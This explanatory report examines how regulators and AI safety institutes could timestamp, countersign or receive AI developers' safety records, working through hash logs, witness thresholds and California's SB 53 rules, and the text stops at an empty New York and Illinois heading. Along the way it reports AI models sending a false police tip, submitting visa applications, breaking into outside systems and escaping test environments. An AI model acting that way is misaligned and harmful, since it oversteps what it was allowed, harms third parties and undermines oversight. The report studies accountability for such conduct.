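# Regulators and AI safety institutes as countersigners or recipients of AI developers' dated safety records

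## What is a dated safety record, and what could a public body do with one?

A dated safety record is a document in which an AI developer records a safety test, risk assessment, incident or decision, along with when it claims to have written the document. Developers keep these records on their own computers and publish some of them, but people outside the company usually cannot check the date or whether the text has changed since. One remedy is for a public body, such as a regulator or a government testing institute, to help establish the date. It could sign and date a digital fingerprint of the record, or accept the record itself as a filing.

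A case from 2026 shows why someone would want such a record. Late on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model made by the US company Anthropic, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic disclosed the case on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

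The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they then found the submission in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and not passed on. In a statement to a local television station, the department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

That complaint covers two delays. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police about nine days later. The police can confirm the date of the tip from their own records. They also have their own date for Anthropic's notice, October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). A note in Anthropic's report gives October 8. There may have been a notice one day and a meeting the next.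 The September 28 date comes only from Anthropic, and no outsider can check it. Nothing suggests that it is wrong, but it separates the time when the company did not know about the tip from the time when it knew and had not yet told anyone.

The federal government soon made that kind of date more important. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, Axios, 2026) includes a statement from the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which ordered AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". Anthropic had just told the State Department about 20 visa applications that one of its models had submitted, one in May and 19 in August. The statement named no penalties and did not explain how officials would establish when a company first knew of an incident, which they would need to do to enforce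 immediate reporting.

### Why the dates matter

Several large developers have published safety frameworks, which are rules for assessing and reducing severe risks from their models. Many of these rules are promises about timing, such as testing a model before releasing it or having certain safeguards running by the day of release. To check whether a company kept such a promise, one has to know when things happened, and the evidence is mostly in the company's own records.

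Test results are the simplest case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes "pre-deployment safety tests" that the company ran in line with its Responsible Scaling Policy. Timing is part of the claim, because the same tests with the same scores would not meet the commitment if staff had run them a week after release.

Risk assessments draw on test results to judge how dangerous a model is. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months. Anyone can check that interval, but it is much harder to tell what evidence the writers had when they finished a report. One Anthropic assessment, which discusses the model Claude Opus 4.6, has a section looking back on the company's development and deployment decisions. Readers can judge that section only by comparing it with what the company wrote when it made the decisions.

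Release decisions raise the same difficulty. In *Claude 4 You*, the blogger thezvi quoted Anthropic's announcement that it had activated stricter safeguards "in conjunction with launching Claude Opus 4". Someone checking that decision would want to know when the company made it and which test results it had by then.

Incident notes are the least tidy, because companies often learn of incidents late and change their minds about them. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on September 9, added a fourth case, from January. The first search had missed a set of transcripts. In the summer, The Decoder reported that Anthropic classed the incidents as infrastructure and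 operational errors, not as failures of alignment, meaning failures of the model to act as its makers intended. By September, Anthropic judged the models' behavior misaligned. Companies should be able to change their minds after an investigation, but outsiders can follow the change only if the earlier version is kept with its date.

### Six ways a record can mislead

In this invented example, a developer called Larkmoor has a model called Heron. Larkmoor's safety framework requires a written risk assessment before any release. If a model breaks into more than 5 of 40 simulated company networks, the release has to wait for stronger safeguards. The 30-page assessment for Heron, dated March 2, reports that the model broke into 3 of the 40 networks and concludes that it can be released. Larkmoor releases Heron on March 16. In June, criminals use it to break into a hospital's network. The hospital's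 lawyers ask what Larkmoor knew in March, and Larkmoor gives them the assessment.

The assessment, or the collection of records around it, could mislead the lawyers in six ways:

- *Backdating.* Larkmoor had no assessment in March. Its staff wrote one in June and put March 2 on the cover.
- *Later editing.* The document does date from March 2, but it originally gave 9 break-ins out of 40. In June somebody changed the 9 to a 3 and left the date alone.
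- *Split views.* Larkmoor keeps a log, a running list of its safety records. It shows a regulator a log containing the version with 9 break-ins, and shows the lawyers a log containing the version with 3. Each log looks complete to the person reading it.
- *Late entry.* On March 10 a tester discovers that Heron can switch off a network's alarms. Larkmoor writes this down on April 20 and dates the note correctly. Every word is true, yet a reader of the log would suppose that the company learned of the problem five weeks after release.
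- *Omission.* Larkmoor ran the break-in test twice, and the worse run never went into any record.
- *False content.* Staff wrote "3 out of 40" on March 2, nobody has touched the file since, and the true number was 9.

The real incidents above mostly involve omission and late entry, with no sign of bad faith. The January break-in was missing from the July disclosure because a search had failed to find it. Later editing is harder for outsiders to judge. For example, the metadata of Anthropic's October 9 report show that it was modified on October 10, but not what changed. It could have been a corrected typo or a layout fix. Forgery may well be rarer than slowness, but outsiders would have difficulty knowing, because they wouldn't notice a competent forgery.

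### Four roles for a public body

Several public bodies could have a role in countersigning or receiving dated safety records. The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models and publishes its findings, including an August 2026 report that led to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce, tests models by agreement with their developers. California's Office of Emergency Services takes reports of critical safety incidents, the serious AI events that state law SB 53 requires developers to report. New York and Illinois have counterparts to this office. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, receives a Safety and Security Model Report from developers that have signed the EU Code of Practice.

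The least demanding thing such a body could do is countersign a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing a single digit produces a completely different one. Nobody can reconstruct 30 pages of prose from the hash. A digital signature is a value that a signer calculates from a message with a secret key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, and if the check succeeds, the holder of the secret key signed exactly that message.

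Larkmoor would send the public body the hash of the Heron assessment. The body would add the date, sign the two together and return the result, called a countersignature. It would never see the assessment and would express no view of it. The signature protects the date from later tampering, but the date comes from the body's own clock and is only as accurate as that clock.

The body has to do more when it receives a full filing. Larkmoor sends all 30 pages, and the body stores them and issues a receipt stating that it received a given document at a given time. An automatic email could serve as a receipt, but a better one would include the document's hash, since otherwise the two sides might later disagree about which version arrived. The body also has to keep the document confidential.

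Reviewing takes staff who understand the subject. An official reads the assessment, compares it with Larkmoor's framework, asks for the raw test output and questions the people who ran the tests. Endorsing goes further, because the body states in its own name that the content of the assessment is accurate or adequate.

The table compares the six problems across the four roles, on the assumption that a body reviewing a record has also received it, and that a body endorsing a record has also reviewed it.

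| Problem | Countersigning a hash | Receiving a full filing | Reviewing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdating | Yes, for dates before the countersignature | Yes, for dates before the receipt | Yes | Same as reviewing |
| Later editing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Same as reviewing |
| Split views | Only with a log, and if readers compare | Yes, if readers can compare copies | Yes, if readers can compare copies | Same as reviewing |
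| Late entry | No | Partly, where a deadline applies | Partly | Same as reviewing |
| Omission | No | Partly, where a filing is due | Partly | Same as reviewing |
| False content | No | No | Partly | Same as reviewing |

Even the plain "yes" entries have conditions. A countersignature of March 2 proves that the Heron assessment existed by that day. An assessment forged in June would lack a March countersignature, but that would look odd only if Larkmoor normally had its assessments countersigned. Larkmoor could also prepare two versions in March, one with 3 break-ins and one with 9, get both hashes countersigned and later produce whichever suited it. The body would not notice, because even nearly identical files have hashes that look nothing alike.

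A log closes most of that gap. A log head is one hash that stands for every entry in the log up to a given moment. A body that countersigns log heads, and checks that Larkmoor has only added to the log, acts as a witness. Both versions would then be in the log as separate entries, and the lawyers could ask about the second. If Larkmoor showed the regulator and the lawyers different logs, their log heads for the same moment would differ, but they would have to compare the heads to find out.

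Countersigning helps little when a record is written late. The body would correctly stamp April 20 on the note about Heron's alarm trick. If Anthropic had written up its discovery in the Philadelphia case on September 28 and obtained a countersignature that evening, outsiders could be sure that the company knew by that date. They still could not rule out that an employee had seen the tip in August, because a signature on a document is no evidence of what people knew before they wrote it. Countersigning also would not have shortened the 72 days before discovery, which made up most of the delay, whereas faster detection would have. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for models probing or escaping a test environment, blocks the attempt and alerts a human at once. Such an alert could also give an incident note a starting time that does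 not depend on anyone's memory.

Filing full records with a public body helps it detect omissions only when it expects something to arrive. If a developer owes a risk report every six months, officials will notice when one is late, but they won't notice that a report delivered on time leaves out a second test run. A body that relies on developers' goodwill has even less basis for detecting omissions. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its model Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute, and developers can presumably withhold documents in the same way.

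Of the four roles, only review adds much protection against omissions and false content, and even that depends on what the reviewer gets to see. The missing January incident is some evidence that review helps. Anthropic found the overlooked transcripts while gathering files to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, so the gap came to light because an outsider was about to read the material. This is a single case, and METR is not a public body, but a countersignature on the July disclosure would have simply preserved the incomplete list. Conrad Stosz, a former head of CAISI, responded to the October disclosures by calling for "independent, credible, third-party verification", as Bot Mutiny noted. Countersigning alone would not provide that, because the countersigner never reads the record.

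Endorsing a record doesn't uncover anything the review missed, but it gives the public the reviewer's conclusion in a form they can use without reading 30 pages. If Larkmoor's true figure was 9, the public body has vouched for a figure of 3.

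## How would a public body countersign a developer's records, step by step?

A public body could either timestamp each record separately or countersign the head of the developer's whole log every week or so. Timestamping is easier to set up, but countersigning the log makes it much harder for the developer to replace a record or secretly keep two versions of it.

### Timestamping a single record

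Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, set out a standard procedure that engineers call RFC 3161. For the Heron assessment it would go as follows:

1. Larkmoor computes the SHA-256 hash of the 30-page file. It sends the hash to the public body, along with the name of the hash method and a nonce, a large random number that it uses only once.
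2. The body checks that it recognizes the method and that the hash has the right length. The standard forbids it to examine the hash any further.
3. The body reads its clock and puts together a token that contains the hash, the time, the nonce and a unique serial number. It signs the token with a key that it uses for nothing else.
4. Larkmoor checks the signature, confirms that the hash and nonce are the ones it sent, and stores the token with the file.

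In June, the hospital's lawyers can hash the file that Larkmoor gives them and compare the result with the hash in the token. They can check the signature using the body's public key, without the body's help.

The token can also include the accuracy of its time. If the time is 14:00:00 with an accuracy of one second, the body created the token between 13:59:59 and 14:00:01. This margin hardly matters for a monthly report, but it could matter if Larkmoor finished a test and approved the release on the same afternoon. Unless the body guarantees the order of its tokens, readers can tell which of two tokens came first only if their times differ by more than the sum of their accuracies.

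The token does not identify Larkmoor, because under the standard the body leaves out who made the request. Larkmoor could solve this by signing the assessment with its own key and having the body timestamp that signature, which the standard allows. The token would then show that Larkmoor had signed this exact text by March 2.

Separate tokens have no connection to each other, however, so Larkmoor could still get two versions timestamped and show only one.

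### Countersigning a log

A log deals with this by tying all the records together in a hash tree. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define the tree with two rules. Here H is the hash method and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end:

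- The hash of a record is H(0 ‖ record).
- The hash of a pair is H(1 ‖ left hash ‖ right hash).

The 0 and 1 stop anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a record. Repeating the second rule until one hash is left gives the log head.

By March 13, Larkmoor's log has four entries: its safety framework, the test plan for Heron, the Heron assessment and the decision to release the model. In this version of the story, the assessment honestly gives 9 break-ins, and the release decision explains why Larkmoor is going ahead anyway. Larkmoor later adds its April note about the alarms and a June note about the hospital. The full tree looks like this, with L1 to L6 as the hashes of the six records:

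```
                 head6
               /       \
          head4         P56
         /     \       /   \
      P12      P34    L5   L6
     /   \    /   \
    L1   L2  L3   L4
```

Suppose the lawyers have the assessment and want to check that it was in the log on March 13, when the public body countersigned head4. They compute L3 from the file, and Larkmoor gives them two more hashes, L4 and P12, which are called an inclusion proof. They combine L3 with L4 to get P34, combine P12 with P34, and compare the result with head4. The two extra hashes are all the lawyers learn about the other records, unless a record is so short and predictable that they could guess its text from its hash.

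A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains all of an older one, in the same order. In June, Larkmoor asks the body, acting as a witness, to countersign head6. The witness still has head4 from March. If Larkmoor has only added to the log since then, head6 equals H(1 ‖ head4 ‖ P56), so the proof is a single hash, P56. The witness computes this formula with its own copy of head4 and checks that the result equals head6.

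Suppose someone at Larkmoor has replaced entry 3 with a version that gives 3 break-ins. L3 changes, and so do P34 and the hash of the first four entries, which becomes head4\*. Larkmoor's new head is H(1 ‖ head4\* ‖ P56). For the witness to accept this head, Larkmoor would need a hash x for which H(1 ‖ head4 ‖ x) equals the new head. It would have to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, which SHA-256 is designed to make infeasible. Larkmoor therefore has no valid proof to send, and the witness refuses to sign.

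Larkmoor also can't restart the comparison from an earlier point. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a current specification for these exchanges, requires the proof to begin at the size that the witness last signed. If Larkmoor submits a different head for a log of the same size, the witness compares the two heads and refuses to sign the new one. The witness may keep the failed request, which Larkmoor signed. Since Larkmoor also signed the March head, it would have trouble denying that it had rewritten the log. It can correct the assessment openly by adding a seventh entry, which leaves the original in place.

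The witness has to check and save each new head in a single step before it replies. Otherwise, two requests arriving together could leave it with an older head on file, and Larkmoor could rewrite any records added after that head.

Both proofs stay small as the log grows. Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof, so a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. A consistency proof for the same log takes at most 21 hashes. A developer's log would probably have closer to a thousand entries, for which an inclusion proof needs about ten hashes. The countersignature can be bigger than either proof. *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, a companion specification, recommends a signature type that resists attacks by quantum computers and takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for the older type.

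### Letting the public body run the log

So far, Larkmoor has run the log and the public body has only checked it, but the body could run the log itself. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026) describe this arrangement, known as SCITT, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard. They designed it for statements about software, such as test results and release approvals, but expect it to work for other kinds of products.

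Larkmoor would sign and submit the assessment, or a hash of it if the text was too sensitive to send. The body would check the signature and any entry rules it had published, add the statement to its log and send back what SCITT calls a receipt. This is a signed inclusion proof, which shows that the statement is in the log. It differs from the receipt for a full filing because the body may never have had the document.

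SCITT also gives each statement a subject. If Larkmoor used "Heron" as the subject for the assessment, the alarm note and any corrections, the lawyers could ask for everything under that name. They would still depend on Larkmoor to label its records honestly.

A public body that runs the log itself has more to maintain. The risk of a split view also moves from the developer to the body, which could now show different logs to different people, so the body would need outside witnesses of its own. A body that wants to do as little as possible would be better off leaving the log with the developer.

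### Why use several witnesses?

A single witness is enough to check that a log only grows, as transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains, but it can't guarantee that everyone sees the same log. If a regulator relies on one witness and the hospital's lawyers rely on another, Larkmoor can keep two logs and show one to each witness. Both witnesses will sign, because each sees a log that only grows.

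Certificate Transparency has this weakness too. Laurie and colleagues note that users could detect a split view by comparing the heads they have received, but their standard doesn't specify how. Browser makers reduce the risk by requiring more than one log. Mozilla requires signed timestamps from two different log operators for a certificate valid for up to 180 days, and three timestamps for a longer-lasting one (Wilson, 2025, *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy*).

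Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, proposed a way to prevent the problem. A log operator sends each new head to a group of witnesses, and readers accept the head only if enough witnesses have signed it. Their system, CoSi, collected signatures from 8,000 witnesses in about two seconds. A few public bodies would not need CoSi, since collecting separate signatures works well for a group that small.

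Suppose readers require signatures from three of five witnesses. Any two groups of three share at least one member, since there are only five witnesses. Larkmoor would need the shared witness to sign both versions of the log, which an honest witness would refuse to do. In general, if readers require *t* signatures from *n* witnesses, any two groups share at least 2*t* − *n* members, and all of them would have to cheat by signing both versions.

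| Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 of 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 of 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 1 |

Adding a witness can weaken protection against split views, in which a developer shows different readers different versions of its records. If readers accept a signature from either of two witnesses, Larkmoor can maintain a split view even when both witnesses behave perfectly. Requiring signatures from three of five witnesses is much safer, and the system still works when two are offline. One dishonest witness could still be enough to make a split view possible, but Larkmoor would have to keep two honest witnesses on each side of the split, and all of them would have to be online for every signature. Requiring four of five gives more protection against split views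 but tolerates only one outage.

A threshold also protects the date. If readers require signatures from three of five witnesses, they won't accept a false time unless three witnesses sign it. Operators of real systems seem to give a lot of weight to outages when they set thresholds. Glasklar Teknik's *Named policies for Sigsum* includes a rule for the Sigsum logging system that requires signatures from two of three named witnesses. The company chose this rule for reliability.

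### What a countersignature can't show

Putting the records in a log does not stop a developer from including false statements or leaving some out. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge in SCITT that registering a statement proves only who made it, and that a company can register some statements and withhold others.

Certificate Transparency discourages omissions because browsers can refuse any certificate that isn't in a log, which gives the companies that issue certificates a strong reason to log all of them. AI developers face no equivalent pressure, because customers can use Heron even if its assessment is missing from the log. A regulator could create some pressure by refusing to accept a record as evidence of compliance unless it was countersigned when it was made.

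A fixed schedule would also help. In the example, Larkmoor got a countersignature in March and didn't ask for another until June, so it had three months to rewrite anything it had added since March 13. If it had to submit a head every Friday, a missed week would be obvious. Certificate Transparency's rule for quiet periods would work here. When no new entries arrive, the log operator signs the same head again with a new timestamp. Weekly heads would also show that the April 20 note about the alarms entered the log between April 17 and April 24, so Larkmoor couldn't later claim to have logged it in March.

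Numbering exposes some other gaps. Each head includes the number of entries in the log, so if Larkmoor hands over five records from a log of six, the lawyers will know one is missing. Larkmoor could also number its test runs and log each one before it starts. If the log shows that run 17 began on February 24 but has no result for it, someone can ask what happened. This would catch a company that ran the break-in test twice and reported only the better result, provided it had logged the start of both runs.

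None of this reveals an event that nobody logged, such as the alarm problem before April 20, or a test that Larkmoor ran without numbering it.

Someone also has to read the entries, because a witness sees only the heads, and an entry may be only a hash. Larkmoor could log two versions of the assessment and describe one as a draft press release. *Transparency Logs*, from transparency.dev, makes the general point that an appropriate party has to check a log's contents in good time. For safety records, that means giving a regulator, a court or an auditor the right to demand the file behind any hash. If Larkmoor then says it has lost a file, the hash proves only that the file existed.

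### What the public body would have to run

The technical requirements are modest. The body needs a signing key that it uses for nothing else, a reliable clock and a server that developers can reach. To act as a witness, it also needs a list of the logs it has agreed to watch and the latest head from each. If 20 developers each sent a head every week, it would sign 1,040 heads a year. By comparison, IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* lists a test witness that accepts up to ten requests a second. IPng, a network operator that offers its witnesses as a courtesy, also publishes the witness's keys, promises to replace them every year and says it will support the service until a date in December 2029. A public body should publish at least its keys, its schedule for replacing them and the date until which it will support the service.

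The public body should also publish a list of everything it signs. Syta and colleagues recommend this for witnesses in general, and for a public body it is the best protection against a stolen key. A thief with the key could sign any hash with any date, even one years in the past, so a forged assessment could carry a valid-looking token dated March 2. Adams and colleagues warn that once a key is stolen, readers can no longer trust any token signed with it, including the genuine ones.

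A complete list of past tokens would let readers separate the real ones from the forgeries, since a forged token dated March 2 would be missing from it. Other organizations need copies of the list, because someone who could steal the key might also be able to edit the list. A second timestamp from another authority would also help, because the thief would need both keys. Logs can get the same protection by requiring a threshold of signatures, such as three of five, so that one stolen key can't produce an acceptable head. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that an operator whose SCITT key has been stolen can go back to the last state of the log before the theft, get a new key and issue new receipts from there.

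Closing the service in an orderly way does much less damage, because anyone can still check old countersignatures with the public key. When a timestamping service shuts down, it revokes the certificate for its key. Under RFC 3161, tokens issued before the revocation stay valid if the operator gives a reason such as "cessation of operation", but if the operator leaves the reason out, readers have to treat all its tokens as invalid. Even without a shutdown, signatures weaken as computers get faster, so the standard recommends timestamping old tokens again from time to time.

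Someone also has to preserve the log. Laurie and colleagues recommend that an operator closing a certificate log stop taking entries, publish a final signed head and keep the log online for as long as people need it. *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* (Valsorda, 2026) explains that when the operators of one certificate log closed part of it in January 2026, they had trouble finding permanent storage for such a large archive. They shared it as a torrent, a file that users download from one another. A developer's log of hashes would be tiny by comparison, but the records it covers might be large.

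Honest mistakes can also end a log. In September 2025, IPng Networks retired part of a certificate log and started a replacement after a software bug put incorrect data into two entries. An operator can't quietly fix a log that is supposed only to grow. If a similar bug affected Larkmoor's log, a witness would see a failed proof and couldn't tell the bug from a cover-up. The public body would therefore need a rule for restarting a log. For example, it could require the developer to keep the old log, explain the fault and put the last countersigned head into the first entry of the new one.

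### Has anyone tried this with AI safety records?

A search of research preprints posted since June 2025 found no proposal or pilot for a public body to countersign AI developers' safety records. The search did not cover news reports or government websites, so a pilot could exist without a paper about it.

The closest work deals with records of what AI agents do, rather than records written by a developer's safety staff. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a system that seals the record of an agent's run with an RFC 3161 timestamp and adds it to a hash-tree log. *Mandato* (2026) timestamps a hash of each batch of agents' decisions so that an auditor can check the log without trusting the company that runs the agent. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) covers receipts for decisions about what an AI system may do, but only as evidence that an organization keeps for itself. All three rely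 on established cryptography that a public body could also use. The public body would have to work out the institutional rules itself, such as which records developers must log, how often they submit a head and who may open the files.

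## What do developers already file with state agencies in California, New York and Illinois?

California began requiring AI developers to send it safety documents in 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. These filings give public bodies some dates that developers don't control. But California's law leaves most safety records with the company, and it doesn't require the office that receives the filings to issue a dated receipt or record a hash.

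### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is better known as SB 53. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train an AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It puts most of its duties on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million.

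These companies publish most of what they write under the Act on their own websites. A large developer must publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

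Developers send California only two kinds of document, both to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Large developers send summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, such as when their own engineers use a model before its release. They send these every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and tell the office about in writing.

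All frontier developers, large or small, must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. The Act puts four things in this class:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury;
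- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to bring out such behavior.

The reporting form has to cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, which could be the police instead of Cal OES. A developer that learns more later may file an amended report but doesn't have to. Cal OES must review the incident reports that developers submit, but it isn't required to review the summaries.

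The Act also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. Large developers are also forbidden to make such statements about whether they follow their safety frameworks. The ban doesn't cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for breaking this rule or for failing to file, report an incident or follow its own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can bring the case. The penalty section names only large developers, so a frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must report incidents but apparently faces no penalty under that section if it doesn't.

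These rules make dates legally significant. If Larkmoor promises in its framework to assess risk before release, a late assessment is a violation. Dating a June assessment March 2 could also be a misleading statement about how the company manages risk. The Attorney General would still have to prove when the staff wrote the assessment.

### What can these filings date?

Suppose SB 53 covers Larkmoor and its model Heron. The March 2 assessment concerns Heron's release to customers, so Larkmoor doesn't file it with Cal OES. It only has to publish a summary online by March 16, the release date. If somebody saves a copy of the web page, the hospital's lawyers can later check what Larkmoor told the public. But they may not learn whether the assessment gave 3 break-ins or 9, because a summary can leave out the number.

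Cal OES receives a summary of a developer's internal-use assessment, but not the assessment itself. Suppose Larkmoor's engineers start using Heron in January, the safety staff assess the risks in February, and Cal OES receives a two-page summary on April 1. The arrival date proves that the summary existed by then, but not when the staff wrote the full assessment. Nor does the summary establish the assessment's exact text, since many different 30-page documents could have the same two-page summary. If Larkmoor rewrote the assessment in June, Cal OES would have no way to tell.

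Larkmoor could prevent this doubt by putting the hash of the full assessment in the summary. The Act doesn't forbid that, but the company would also have to keep the file. The Act requires developers who black out parts of published documents to keep the full text for five years, but it has no similar rule for the assessments behind the summaries.

Developers must file summaries only of assessments they have made, so a quarter with no filing could mean that Larkmoor missed its deadline or that it had nothing to summarize. A one-line filing reporting no new assessments would remove the ambiguity.

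The main difficulty with incident reports is the date of discovery. The 15-day deadline runs from that date, which the developer supplies, and the Act doesn't require the report to state it. If Larkmoor learns of an incident on May 1 and reports it on May 30, it is two weeks late. But it could say it discovered the incident on May 20, and nothing in the filing would contradict this.

Still, once Cal OES receives the report on May 30, Larkmoor can't claim that it first heard of the incident in June. The report also preserves the company's first account if the office keeps the original after receiving an amended version, though the Act doesn't specifically require this.

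Cal OES may do more in practice than the Act requires. Its public page for the reporting portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, invites developers and members of the public to submit reports confidentially, but doesn't mention a receipt, a timestamp or a hash. The portal may well send a confirmation, as many online forms do, and its server presumably records when each report arrives. But a confirmation without a hash wouldn't show which version Larkmoor sent, and the hospital's lawyers couldn't get the filing through a public-records request, because both kinds of filing are exempt.

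### The incidents and models that SB 53 leaves out

The best-known AI incidents of 2026 did not have to appear in any of these filings. In one, agents made by OpenAI broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California said this did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, argued that Governor Gavin Newsom should not have vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

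*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that no breakout had clearly met the definition of an incident by late November. Three of the four classes of incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, so a model that only breaks into a company and reads its files doesn't qualify under those three. The fourth class, deception of the developer, can apply when nobody is hurt, but a model that hacks another company does not in itself deceive its developer. The developer would also have to conclude that the behavior showed materially increased catastrophic risk.

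The hospital attack in the Larkmoor example would probably fall outside the definition, even if patients had died. Criminals were directing Heron, so the model had not escaped human control or acted without human oversight.

Fischer and Presta describe two cases that show what a wider duty might have changed. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. OpenAI later said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of finishing its investigation first. SB 53 doesn't define "discovering", so a company in the same position could argue that the 15 days began only when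 its investigation ended.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI governance research organization, recommends requiring developers to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends trying out legal protections for developers that report early and candidly, which could make companies less inclined to wait until they have a complete account. The brief also proposes specifying what data developers must preserve. A date on an incident report is much more useful if investigators can still compare the report with the system logs from that day.

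SB 53's computing threshold leaves out some models. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations in training. If Kaplan counted operations as the Act does, most of that year's Claude models are not "frontier models" under California law. Anthropic would then have no duty to report incidents involving them or to summarize the risks of using them internally, though it would still have these duties for any model above the threshold.

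That is an inference from the Act's definitions, and it depends on how compute is counted. The Act counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. A figure that omits some of this work could put a model below 10^26 operations even if its total under the Act is higher.

The threshold also makes omissions harder to detect. Outsiders can't easily measure how much computing went into a model, and Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude had typically been too high. If Cal OES receives no report about a model, it may not know whether the developer owed one. The Act requires California's Department of Technology to review the main definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and to consider in that review whether people outside a company can verify which models the law covers.

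Employees can sometimes report what a company has not filed. The Act's whistleblower rules use a broader definition that also covers general-purpose AI models below the computing threshold. The rules protect employees responsible for handling critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General about a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Such a report would have its own date and could reveal a record that the company never filed.

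### How the bill changed in 2025

The Attorney General was originally going to receive the incident reports too. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, Wiener proposed the transparency rules in July 2025 as amendments to an existing bill. They left out the developer liability that had made SB 1047 controversial. A California State Assembly committee analysis from that month describes reports going to the Attorney General within 15 days. It defines a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the final law lowers the number of people to 50 and counts serious injuries as well as deaths.

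By September, the recipient had changed from the Attorney General, who can sue over a late report, to the state's emergency office, Cal OES. Cal OES knows when a report arrived and may pass it to other state agencies, but doesn't have to, so the Attorney General might not hear of a missed deadline promptly.

California's enacted law counts the 15 days from when the company discovers the incident, but a September analysis from the State Assembly describes them as running from the incident. The committee's staff may have been using shorthand. The starting point matters to anyone checking dates, because a victim's records can often confirm when an incident happened but not when the company discovered it. But a deadline that ran from the incident would expire before some companies knew anything was wrong, as it would have in the Philadelphia case.

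Legislators also dropped a requirement for outside audits, so the final law doesn't require anyone outside a company to check its records. A large developer must describe in its safety framework its approach to using third parties to assess risks, and must state in its transparency reports to what extent outside evaluators took part.

### New York and Illinois

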